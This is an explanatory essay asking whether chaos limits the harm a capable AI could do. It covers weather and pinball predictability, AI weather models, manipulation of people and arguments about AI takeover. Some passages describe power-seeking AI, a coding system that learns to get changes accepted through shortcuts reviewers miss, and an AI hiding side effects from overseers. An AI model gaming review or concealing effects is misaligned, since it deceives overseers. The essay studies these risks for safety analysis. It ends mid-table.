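# Does unpredictability limit the harm a powerful agent can do?

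## The question, and the argument from unpredictability

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether the world's unpredictability offers any protection against a very capable machine. Some find it reassuring that nobody, however clever, can forecast the weather, the oceans or human affairs very far ahead. Others reply that an agent can achieve its aims without long forecasts, or that an agent that acts on a large scale without foreseeing the consequences is dangerous for that reason. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, such as a person, company, government or AI system.

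Suppose an AI system runs a group of chemical plants, trades on several stock exchanges and directs experiments in a few hundred laboratories. If its owner asks whether it will rain in Lisbon on a particular afternoon next month, the system can do no better than give the usual share of wet afternoons for the season. More computers would hardly help. Both sides of the debate can accept this, but they disagree about what it implies for the plants, exchanges and laboratories. One view is that the system will face the same limit wherever its actions affect something complicated, so it can do much less harm than its intelligence suggests. The other view is that the system can run a chemical plant well, or cause a disaster with it, without being able to forecast the rain.

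### The argument in four lines

The reassuring argument runs as follows.

1. To do great harm, an agent needs a plan.
2. To make a plan work, the agent must predict what its actions will lead to.
3. Chaos limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict.
4. So there is a limit to the harm that any intelligence can do.

The steps come from several authors, not all of whom argue as far as line 4. Premise 1 is mostly implicit. It belongs to a familiar kind of story, which *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, retells in order to reject it. An AI in a sealed box says something to its keeper, the keeper speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends in tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because some event along the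 chain will depend on something chaotic, and the plan will fail there. The group adds that not many people base their worries on such a story.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, builds premise 2 into its definition of intelligence. It defines one agent as more intelligent than another if it is better at predicting the future, anticipating how its own actions may change that future, and choosing the actions most likely to reach its goals. If thinking is for predicting and planning, then any limit on prediction also limits how useful thinking can be. *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, an essay from the same investigation as the AI Impacts page, links planning to prediction just as closely. It says that a player who cannot predict what will happen "cannot plan a strategy" that does consistently well. AI Impacts estimates that no intelligence can predict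 a pinball game more than 12 bounces ahead.

Premise 3 is a claim about mathematics and physics. A chaotic system follows fixed laws, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so two copies that begin almost alike soon behave quite differently. The rate of that growth is the error growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. Better instruments and bigger computers can extend the horizon only so far, because some of the error at the start comes from physics rather than poor equipment. Heat jostles molecules, and under quantum mechanics no one can know exactly both where a particle is and how it is moving. The uncertainty that remains however much the forecaster knows or computes is called irreducible uncertainty. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*,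 Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider an intelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to less capable intelligences.

The 2020 paper concludes that future machines may predict and plan only marginally better than people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of autonomous machines that outsmart and manipulate humanity. The paper judges this unlikely, partly because people could still build other machines as tools to compete with the autonomous ones. Heninger and Johnson do not go that far. They argue that skill in some domains has a ceiling that no intelligence can pass, and that people may therefore be harder to manipulate than pessimists suppose, but they state explicitly that chaos does not make intelligence useless.

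Premises 1 to 3 do not settle whether the "limit" in line 4 is low or so high that it makes no practical difference. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a direct reply to arguments of this family, raises the same problem. It reconstructs the reasoning as a proof that superintelligence is impossible, then points out that the same steps would prove human beings impossible too. Since humans do make plans and carry them out, the argument needs another premise. The paper suggests that the missing premise is that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, so a cleverer mind would have little left to work on except noise. That premise is much harder to defend than the claim that chaos exists.

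### Laplace's intelligence

A thought experiment from 1814 underlies the dispute. In *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything that exists, and can analyse it all. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". It would know the past and the future of everything, from the largest bodies in the universe to the lightest atom.

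Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, but that knowledge moved people towards it. His example was astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and when it would next pass the sun. In Laplace's view, a molecule of air follows a curve as fixed as any planet's. The only difference is human ignorance, and probability is partly a measure of that ignorance.

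Heninger and Johnson write that one reason people expect so much of superintelligence is that, if the world is as predictable as Laplace suggests, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit its regularity and excel at anything. They answer this argument without disputing determinism. Perhaps exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, but anyone can get only approximate knowledge of the present, and once chaos has had time to amplify the errors, that no longer gives even approximate knowledge of the future.

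### Less than omniscient, and how much more capable?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained in a comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay that it conflates the claim that a machine could not be Laplace's intelligence with the claim that it could not be much more capable than people. The essay's title is about omniscience, but its opening is about whether there is "ample headroom" above humans, where headroom means the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Byrnes believes that a superintelligence would not be omniscient and also that the headroom is ample. He gives the example of an AI that reproduces the behaviour of ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed, all working together and in charge of trillions of robot bodies. Such an AI could still be no better than anyone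 else at predicting next month's rain.

The illustration involves more than skill at single tasks. Harm depends on the capability gap, which is the difference between what one agent and another can bring about, whatever its source. Better forecasts, speed, greater numbers, control of machinery, or a set of passwords could each create such a gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the same term in its prediction that supervision will become harder as the gap between the AI and its overseer widens.

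A person can therefore believe in firm limits while expecting very large effects. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, does so in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns and regards physical laws as absolute, but he also expects that intelligence "increasingly routes around" other constraints. Some readers thought even this too cautious, because they saw no reason to assume that so much added intellectual labour would fail to overcome the obstacles he lists.

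In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a related reassurance. They argue that AI will change society over decades because the outside world limits how fast it can be developed and adopted. Where errors have serious consequences, developers cannot let a system learn by failing thousands of times, and organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new tool. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. None of this depends on chaos, so someone could accept it and reject the argument from unpredictability, or the reverse.

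### Where the replies strike

Critics who accept the mathematics of chaos can still reject premise 2 by arguing that plans need much less long-range prediction than the argument assumes. One commenter on the essay noted that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. A roof, for example, works without a forecast. Feedback control does too, because it repeatedly measures the current state and corrects it, as a helmsman holds a course through waves that nobody foresaw. An agent can also avoid situations it cannot predict. Good pinball players do this, and a reader of the pinball essay replied that controlling something usually looks like such avoidance.

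In defense of premise 2, another participant in the same discussion insisted that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. According to a further comment, an agent might steer a chaotic system, but only while it keeps intervening, because the system drifts off course once the corrections stop. Even a helmsman has to predict a few seconds ahead, so the disagreement narrows to how far ahead an agent must predict between corrections, and whether an agent bent on harm could keep making them while other people tried to stop it.

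Other critics reject premise 1. They say an agent can cause great harm without planning to, as a side effect of pursuing some other aim. These critics can accept premise 3 in full and see it as a reason for worry. If no intelligence can see far ahead, then neither can the system that runs the chemical plants, and even if it is trying to help, sooner or later it may cause harm that it would have avoided had it foreseen it.

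The same agent can manage well without long forecasts, as the critics of premise 2 describe, and still do damage because it lacks them, as the critics of premise 1 describe. The two descriptions seem to be in tension, but both can hold because feedback corrects only what the agent measures. Suppose an AI running a plant has a partial model, one that leaves out some things its actions affect and people care about. It could hold the plant's output steady for years while a compound it has no sensor for builds up in the river downstream.

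### Bad aims, badly stated goals, poor foresight

How reassuring unpredictability is depends on where the harm comes from. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns agents with bad aims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the worry that people will create agents much more intelligent than themselves, and that such agents would have reasons to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. Such an agent needs plans and must carry them out against people who resist, so the argument from unpredictability fits this case better than any other.

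Harm can also come from a badly stated goal. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and his daughter did too. *AIs as Modern Genies* applies the legend to people who give tasks to AI agents, since they, like Midas, cannot list in advance every restriction they would want. Designers can make the same error in training. The DeepMind paper imagines a system that writes software and is rewarded whenever a proposed code change goes into use. Its designers wanted good code, but the system learns to get changes accepted, which it can do with mediocre tests and shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice.

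An agent can also have good aims but poor foresight. Foresight here means the ability to predict what one's actions will lead to, including unintended effects. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, allows for this case by defining an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, a definition that covers motives but not knowledge. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but still makes mistakes, perhaps because the assistant does not know that an action has a certain side effect, or knows of the effect but not that the operator would mind it. More knowledge would make the assistant better, but not more aligned in Christiano's sense. Similarly, a well-meaning agent here is one whose aims are good by the standards of those affected, even if its knowledge is poor.

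We can tell these cases apart by imagining that, before the agent acts, someone explains to it exactly what harm will follow, and the agent believes the explanation. An agent with bad aims goes ahead. So does an agent with a badly stated goal, because the goal as stated gives the harm no weight. A well-meaning agent stops or looks for another way, so only the missing forecast keeps it from behaving better. In practice the cases can overlap. For example, a well-meaning assistant may misunderstand a clumsy instruction.

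A short-sighted, or myopic, agent gives little or no weight to effects beyond the near future, though it may foresee them. This differs from being unable to predict those effects, but it can cause the same damage. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* quotes Christiano on how such a bias could arise without anyone choosing it. In his example, someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him or build a good model of how he behaves. Such techniques are powerful for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, so an agent that learns this way gets good at achieving results it can check soon.

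Informed oversight, one of the main safeguards that researchers propose against bad aims, also doesn't protect against poor foresight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes it as oversight in which the overseer tries to learn everything the AI knew when it produced a plan. If the overseer asks for the plan's main side effects, the AI must either disclose them or hide them, and hiding them would leave traces in its reasoning. But an honest AI can disclose only the side effects it has noticed. The paper gives the example of an AI that designs a new compound with destructive properties nobody suspected. It classifies such cases as "mistakes", harms that an AI causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to them.

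In the same paper, the authors doubt that mistakes alone are likely to cause severe harm. They argue that defences built to withstand enemies should also withstand accidents, and that where enemies are not a concern, ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They see two main exceptions. One is military use, where competition may push people to deploy a system despite the risk. The other is research that creates a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger. Their example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. They suggest that an AI might have developed it without knowing the danger if scientists had not already warned about it.

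Their category is narrower than poor foresight, though. They define a mistake as coming from a fairly short series of outputs, during which society stays roughly the same. The compound that collects in the river for twenty years would not count, and would be closer to what they call structural risks, which are harms that nobody intends and whose causes work slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them.

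## How small errors limit prediction in weather and oceans

Every weather forecast starts from measurements that are slightly wrong. Suppose the error at the start is δ and the atmosphere's error growth rate is λ. After a time t, the error has grown to about δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which depends on what the forecast is for. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

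T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Halving the error growth rate λ doubles the forecast horizon. Better measurements help much less, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon.

*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an example from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory. Suppose temperature readings are off by 1 °C and errors double every four days. The error is 4 °C after eight days, which most people would tolerate, but 32 °C after twenty. If the readings were ten times more accurate and the doubling time stayed the same, the error would reach 4 °C after about 21 days instead of eight. Another tenfold improvement would extend this to about 35 days.

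A forecast error levels off, or saturates, once the forecast differs from the actual weather as much as two randomly chosen days in the same season differ from each other.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The same arithmetic gives the pinball limit mentioned earlier. In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger imagines a flat, frictionless table with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

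Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in directions that differ by an angle dθ. Since db = R cos θ dθ, dθ is at least db/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) db. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

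Each bounce multiplies an error by 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. If two balls start an atom's width apart, 10⁻¹⁰ m, the gap grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely extends the prediction by ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces.

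| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom's width) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |

Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to argue that nobody can place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is probably too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow a starting error as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, the last row of the table. A better reason for a limit near the size of an atom is that the disks are made of atoms that heat keeps in motion. But the exact limit matters little, because ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces.

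The table also shows the capability gap in this one task. An engineer who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, while an intelligence with perfect equipment, limited only by the graininess of matter, can predict about twelve.

### Lorenz's stronger claim

On the pinball table, reducing the initial error always lets us predict somewhat further ahead. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, reducing it further eventually adds almost no time. According to the abstract of his paper, quoted in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), two states that differ by a small error become as different as two states chosen at random within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

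Small errors limit weather prediction because the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, which affect each other. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of the large systems double roughly every three days, errors in clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. An error in the eddies then spreads to the cloud and to the whole system.

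Palmer illustrates this with the grid of a weather model. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are good for seven days, and its owners buy a computer that can handle boxes half as wide. The model now includes smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again adds half of that. Even if the owners continued forever, they would get

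7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The horizon formula with a fixed λ misses this, because here the growth rate rises as the error shrinks.

The factor of ½ is only an illustration. In a real fluid, it depends on how much energy the small motions carry compared with the large ones. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, explains the condition Lorenz found for a finite horizon. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so a larger k means smaller motions. The horizon is finite if energy falls off more gently than k⁻³. Otherwise, a forecaster can extend it without limit by shrinking the error. A rough calculation shows why. If energy falls off as k⁻ᵖ, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to k to the power −(3 − p)/2. For p = 5/3, the value for ordinary turbulence, halving an eddy's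 size multiplies its turnover time by about 0.63, and the series adds up to 2.7 times its first term. For p = 3, the factor is exactly 1, so the sum grows without limit.

In the atmosphere, energy falls off with wavenumber k at close to k⁻³ for large weather systems, but closer to k⁻⁵ᐟ³ at scales below about 400 km. If Lorenz was right, these small scales set the final limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

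As of 2024, when Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, behave this way. Palmer, Döring and Seregin had also called it an open question in *The real butterfly effect* (2014), though they thought simulations and real forecasts supported a version of the claim for errors that are small compared with weather systems but much larger than the scale at which viscosity smooths out the flow. They added that the effect comes and goes. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, therefore overstated the case when he told Penn State that Lorenz had "proved" that a horizon exists even in principle.

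In the Physics Today article *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that the flap of an actual butterfly's wings is too small to cause a tornado, because friction between molecules damps it out first. Many larger errors still limit prediction.

Shen and colleagues make the more serious objection that Lorenz's 1969 model suits the atmosphere poorly. It consists of 21 linear equations and leaves out both friction and the process by which storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In 1984, Lorenz himself noted that his model lost all predictability within a day and a half for motions 625 to 1,250 km across, while the behaviour of an actual forecasting model suggested four or five days. When he changed how energy was spread among the scales, the horizon in his own model grew to about that length. So the 1969 paper explains well how a finite horizon could arise,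 but its estimate of the horizon's length is unreliable.

### How long the horizon is

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than the 1969 paper. In the 1960s, the planners of an international research programme needed to know whether long forecasts were feasible, partly to justify the cost. A committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared the few global models available. According to Lorenz's later account, errors doubled every five days in one model, doubled every ten days in another, and did not grow at all in a third. The committee's 1966 report adopted the five-day doubling time, at which an error of one degree grows to about seven degrees in two weeks. It put the limit of prediction at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

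Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) re-examined the report in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* and found that in one set of its runs, predictability in the Northern Hemisphere lasted 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the kind of error introduced. They consider the two-week limit a reasonable extrapolation from early models, not a law of physics, and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate.

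Later models are far more detailed. Judt used one with cells about 4 km wide, small enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly, and ran it for 20 days from conditions in October 2012. He then repeated the run after randomly changing the starting temperatures by about a hundredth of a degree, much less than any real measurement error. He treated the first run as the truth, so the model counted as perfect and any difference between the runs came from the changed temperatures.

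The differences first grew in thunderstorms and along weather fronts, where their energy doubled in less than an hour. Over the first two days it rose by three to four orders of magnitude. Growth then slowed, and the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, doubled about every 42 hours until it saturated on day 17. Only one of Judt's three pairs of runs lasted that long, so he gives the limit as two to three weeks. Judt (2020), in *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions*, reanalysed the same simulations and found a limit of a little over two weeks in the middle latitudes and near the poles, but more than 20 days in the tropics.

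A 2019 study led by Fuqing Zhang at Penn State, with Emanuel as a coauthor, examined how far better measurements could extend weather forecasts in the middle latitudes. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather there reached about ten days ahead. Zhang's team found that cutting the starting error to a tenth of its current size would extend that by up to five days.

This fits the horizon formula well. If errors double every 42 hours, making the starting errors ten times smaller should add a little under six days. But a second tenfold improvement would probably not add another five or six. Judt started from far smaller errors than Zhang's team considered, yet his horizon was only a couple of days longer. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the result is what we would expect from Lorenz's argument. Reducing fairly large starting errors can extend the horizon by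 days, but once the errors are tiny, they grow so fast in thunderstorms that halving them again may add less than an hour.

### A month of accurate weather, in hindsight

One recent result appears to exceed the limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) accurately simulated day-by-day weather for about a month. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind trained on decades of data from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model.

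Vonich and Hakim looked for starting conditions that would improve GraphCast's forecasts. They began with the reanalysis for a given date in 2020, ran GraphCast forward, and compared the result with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the forecast's error. They adjusted the starting state to reduce that error, ran the model again, and repeated this hundreds of times. They first fitted two days of weather, then five, then eight, and so on up to fourteen.

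They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of the year. Ten days out, the adjusted runs had on average 86% less squared error than ordinary GraphCast forecasts, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. The average reduction means the typical miss shrank by about 63%.

For 61 of the dates, they repeated the work with more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of later weather. On average, the simulated height of the 500 hPa surface then stayed measurably closer to the real weather for 33 days than chance would allow. For 27.5 days, it met the usual standard for a useful forecast.

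But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed the weather for the rest of March to find the right starting conditions for 1 March. They say they have no way of finding such conditions in real time. The later weather helps because the same growth of errors that ruins prediction makes a system's later path very informative about its start. In pinball, someone who watches a ball through twelve bounces, and sees where it ends up to within a couple of centimetres, can work out where it started to within an atom's width.

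Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors rather than correcting errors in the weather data. Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, which works differently. They reduced its four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and made some individual forecasts worse. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Vonich and Hakim had found similar gains in both models and concluded that model error mattered little. The larger sample suggests that it does matter. However, part of the difference between the models' gains may arise because Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and accepts only about half of the adjusted information.

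Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average of all their corrections to every starting state, which a forecaster could do in advance. This reduced error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all the benefit came from corrections specific to each date, which required knowing the later weather.

There is some good evidence that the corrections are more than a numerical artifact. They were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research suggests that the reanalysis makes this circulation too weak. Tests on twelve dates with a second reanalysis gave similar results. So there are probably better starting states than the ones forecasters use. It is harder to tell whether the atmosphere itself can be predicted for a month, because that depends on whether errors in GraphCast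 grow as they do in real air.

### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

When Vonich and Hakim added small random errors to the starting states of GraphCast, an AI weather model, the errors shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. The errors didn't show the initial burst of growth that Judt saw in thunderstorms. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the model may be right, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. If so, weather could be predictable further ahead than Lorenz thought.

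Tobias Selz and George Craig found the same gap in 2023. As Palmer describes the experiment, they gave physics-based models and Pangu-Weather a starting error one thousandth the size of a realistic one. The error grew quickly in the physics-based models, even at low resolution, but not in Pangu-Weather. Palmer's explanation is that real weather data always contain small-scale errors that are already nearly as large as they can get, so an AI model's training data contain no examples of tiny errors growing.

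Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose and directly test a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Weather data leave out small, fast motions. An AI model trained on such data learns the average effect of those motions on the large-scale flow, but not how errors in them grow. It therefore forecasts large patterns well, but the atmosphere it simulates is simpler and calmer than the real one.

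They tested this on a system of equations with eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, with long steps between data points, had an error growth rate about eight times smaller than the true system's. Networks trained on all the variables behaved more like the true system but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse.

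The same pattern showed up in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts from the 24-hour version were useful for 9.3 days. Errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop could come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds error. The smaller system is better evidence because its true equations are known.

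They also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and its results stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible with the real equations, because friction and mixing destroy information and a calculation that reverses them becomes unstable. A model that can do this has learned to simulate an atmosphere smoother than the real one.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, checked four newer AI systems that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, uncertainty spread from smaller scales to larger ones, as it should. They conclude that the models still struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a single start date, and at scales of about 400 km, three of the four systems began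 with errors that were already saturated, so they had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, started with errors small enough to show rapid growth at that scale, and its errors did not grow.

This makes the month-long simulations weak evidence about the real atmosphere, because accurate starting conditions help for too long in a model whose errors grow too slowly. But Vonich and Hakim compared their runs with actual weather rather than with another simulation, so GraphCast's slow error growth can't fully explain their results. The true limit of prediction may be somewhat longer than two weeks, but no forecaster has reached it yet.

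Hurricanes are steered by large-scale winds, which are easier to predict, but driven by thunderstorms, where errors grow fastest. Judt's simulation produced Hurricane Sandy in the Caribbean but sent it the wrong way after the Bahamas. Leading forecasting centres now routinely use AI models, which are strongest on large-scale flow and so should help predict a storm's path. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that such models have trouble with extremes unlike anything in their training data, citing a study on tropical cyclones among others. A forecaster relying on these models could therefore be very accurate in an ordinary season but fail on an unusually extreme storm.

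### Slower water, longer horizons

The ocean is also chaotic, but it changes more slowly, and in the horizon formula slower error growth lengthens a forecast more than almost any improvement in instruments. If errors in a current double every ten days and errors in the air above it double every two days, the same relative precision allows a forecast five times as long for the current.

Eddies, the ocean's version of storms, are rotating masses of water, typically tens to hundreds of kilometres across. Many last for weeks or months. Forecasters can follow them over weeks, but it is much harder to predict exactly when one will break off from a current. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, develops over several months as heat moves through the upper ocean, so forecasts of it can reach seasons ahead. Shen and colleagues' 2024 paper quotes a passage in which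 Lorenz names it among the features of the climate that remain partly predictable beyond a month.

Some of the ocean's predictability carries over to the air. A warm Pacific makes a wet winter more likely in some places and a dry one more likely in others, but it doesn't help predict which days will be wet. Judt's model did not simulate a changing ocean, so his limit of two to three weeks leaves out this kind of seasonal knowledge. How far ahead the weather can be predicted depends on which aspect of it is being predicted.

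### What chaos leaves predictable

Chaos can make it impossible to predict the particular path a system will take, but its averages, such as the usual share of wet afternoons in Lisbon, often remain predictable. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that people can reliably predict the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems even when they can't predict the details, and that a superintelligence might do so better.

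Forecasters can also estimate how uncertain a forecast is by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting points and checking how far the results spread. The narrower the spread, the more predictable the weather. Palmer writes that aid agencies now send food and medicine ahead of a disaster when its probability passes a threshold they chose beforehand, so they no longer have to wait for a definite forecast or for the disaster itself.

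The effect of a steady push is also often predictable. July in Lisbon will be warmer than January because the sun is higher, though no one can predict the order of hot and cool days far in advance. If someone tilts Heninger's flat pinball table, the bounces stay just as unpredictable, but the balls will tend to end up at the lower end. Climate projections similarly estimate how the averages shift when greenhouse gases trap more heat, not what the weather will be on a particular day in 2080.

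This matters for the argument from unpredictability because many kinds of harm require only a change in the averages. An agent could warm the planet, deliberately or as a side effect, without knowing the weather on any particular day. People trying to foresee that harm would not need daily forecasts either.

Predicting how a system will respond to a push still requires a model that includes the right causes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which simplified AI models that lacked some of a system's variables failed to reproduce its response to outside forcing. A model can closely match a system's past averages and still wrongly predict what happens when someone changes the conditions.

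Heninger and Johnson also describe two kinds of chaos in which even the averages cannot be predicted. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time, so a long record is a poor guide to what comes next. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into one of several quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts, and a forecaster who cannot measure the starting state precisely enough cannot tell which averages will apply. Some regularities may survive even then, such as the way a fluid's energy is spread across large and small motions. But an agent that relies on the old averages in such a system could be wrong for years, and a longer record of the past would not have helped.

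## How much advantage better forecasting gives over people

Nobody can forecast a chaotic system beyond its prediction horizon, but people's forecasts may not yet reach that far. How much unpredictability protects people depends on how much better than them a powerful agent could forecast, and on what it could do with that advantage.

AI Impacts compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so even a superintelligence could plan its moves no better than an ordinary adult. In chess, the best program has been stronger than the best person since 1997. In pinball, chaos makes the ball's path too unpredictable to plan for after a few bounces, so an AI could outscore a person only through faster reactions or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. Of the three, only chess leaves much room for better planning. Whether an AI could take control from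 humanity depends partly on how many of the skills it would need also leave that room.

The advantage also depends on how quickly skill rises with intelligence before reaching the ceiling. In weather forecasting it rises slowly, because each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by at most a few days. Heninger and Johnson expect chaos to produce similar diminishing returns elsewhere, including in attempts to manipulate people.

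### Predicting and manipulating people

AI Impacts argues that chaos would prevent an AI from choosing what to say to someone by testing a thousand opening sentences on a simulation of their brain. Where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. The AI would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people behave, which people already use when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. After the first second, these rules might even predict behavior better than a detailed simulation, just as seasonal averages predict the weather a month ahead better than a detailed model does.

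Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic or just noisy. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers flashed a light at a retina. Below 9 flashes a second, the neurons responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, the pattern repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the response became chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. Recordings from the whole human brain clearly show chaos during epileptic seizures.

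The rabbits are awkward for the argument, because a manipulator gets to choose the stimulus, and a familiar one made the neurons more regular.

AI Impacts also argues that complete control of a brain would require corrections more than once a second, some made inside the skull with microscopic precision. But manipulation requires far less than complete control. If a fraudulent letter persuades one reader in 500, a sender who can't predict any individual reader's response will still persuade about 2,000 people out of a million. Chaos therefore protects a population much less from a manipulator who doesn't care who is fooled than it protects particular people from a plan that depends on exactly what they will do. AI Impacts suggests checking how successful the most skilled human brainwashers are, but had not done so when it made the argument, so a low limit on how well manipulation can work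 remains a conjecture.

### Why returns might fall with the time horizon

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a more practical version of the ceiling argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They argue that skill at processing information helps less over longer time horizons. A sophisticated model predicts next week's weather much better than a simple one, but its advantage disappears as the forecasts reach further ahead. They expect the same in human affairs. They think AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it would have nearly as large an advantage in running a company or a country, where results take years and depend on many people's choices.

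An AI with long-term goals of its own would face people equipped with short-term AI. These systems do bounded tasks whose results someone can check, such as designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another that uses AI for everything. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any.

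They say AI could take over only if systems with long-term goals were so much more useful in several key domains that anyone who refused to use them would fall behind. They doubt this, partly because of the diminishing returns. They also think engineers may be able to extract the useful parts of such a system without its goals. Checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, so even a very complex system could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker. They also expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, which makes long-term goals less likely to emerge.

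Their evidence from human careers comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The Swedish army tests recruits' cognitive ability, and the study matched men's scores to their later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
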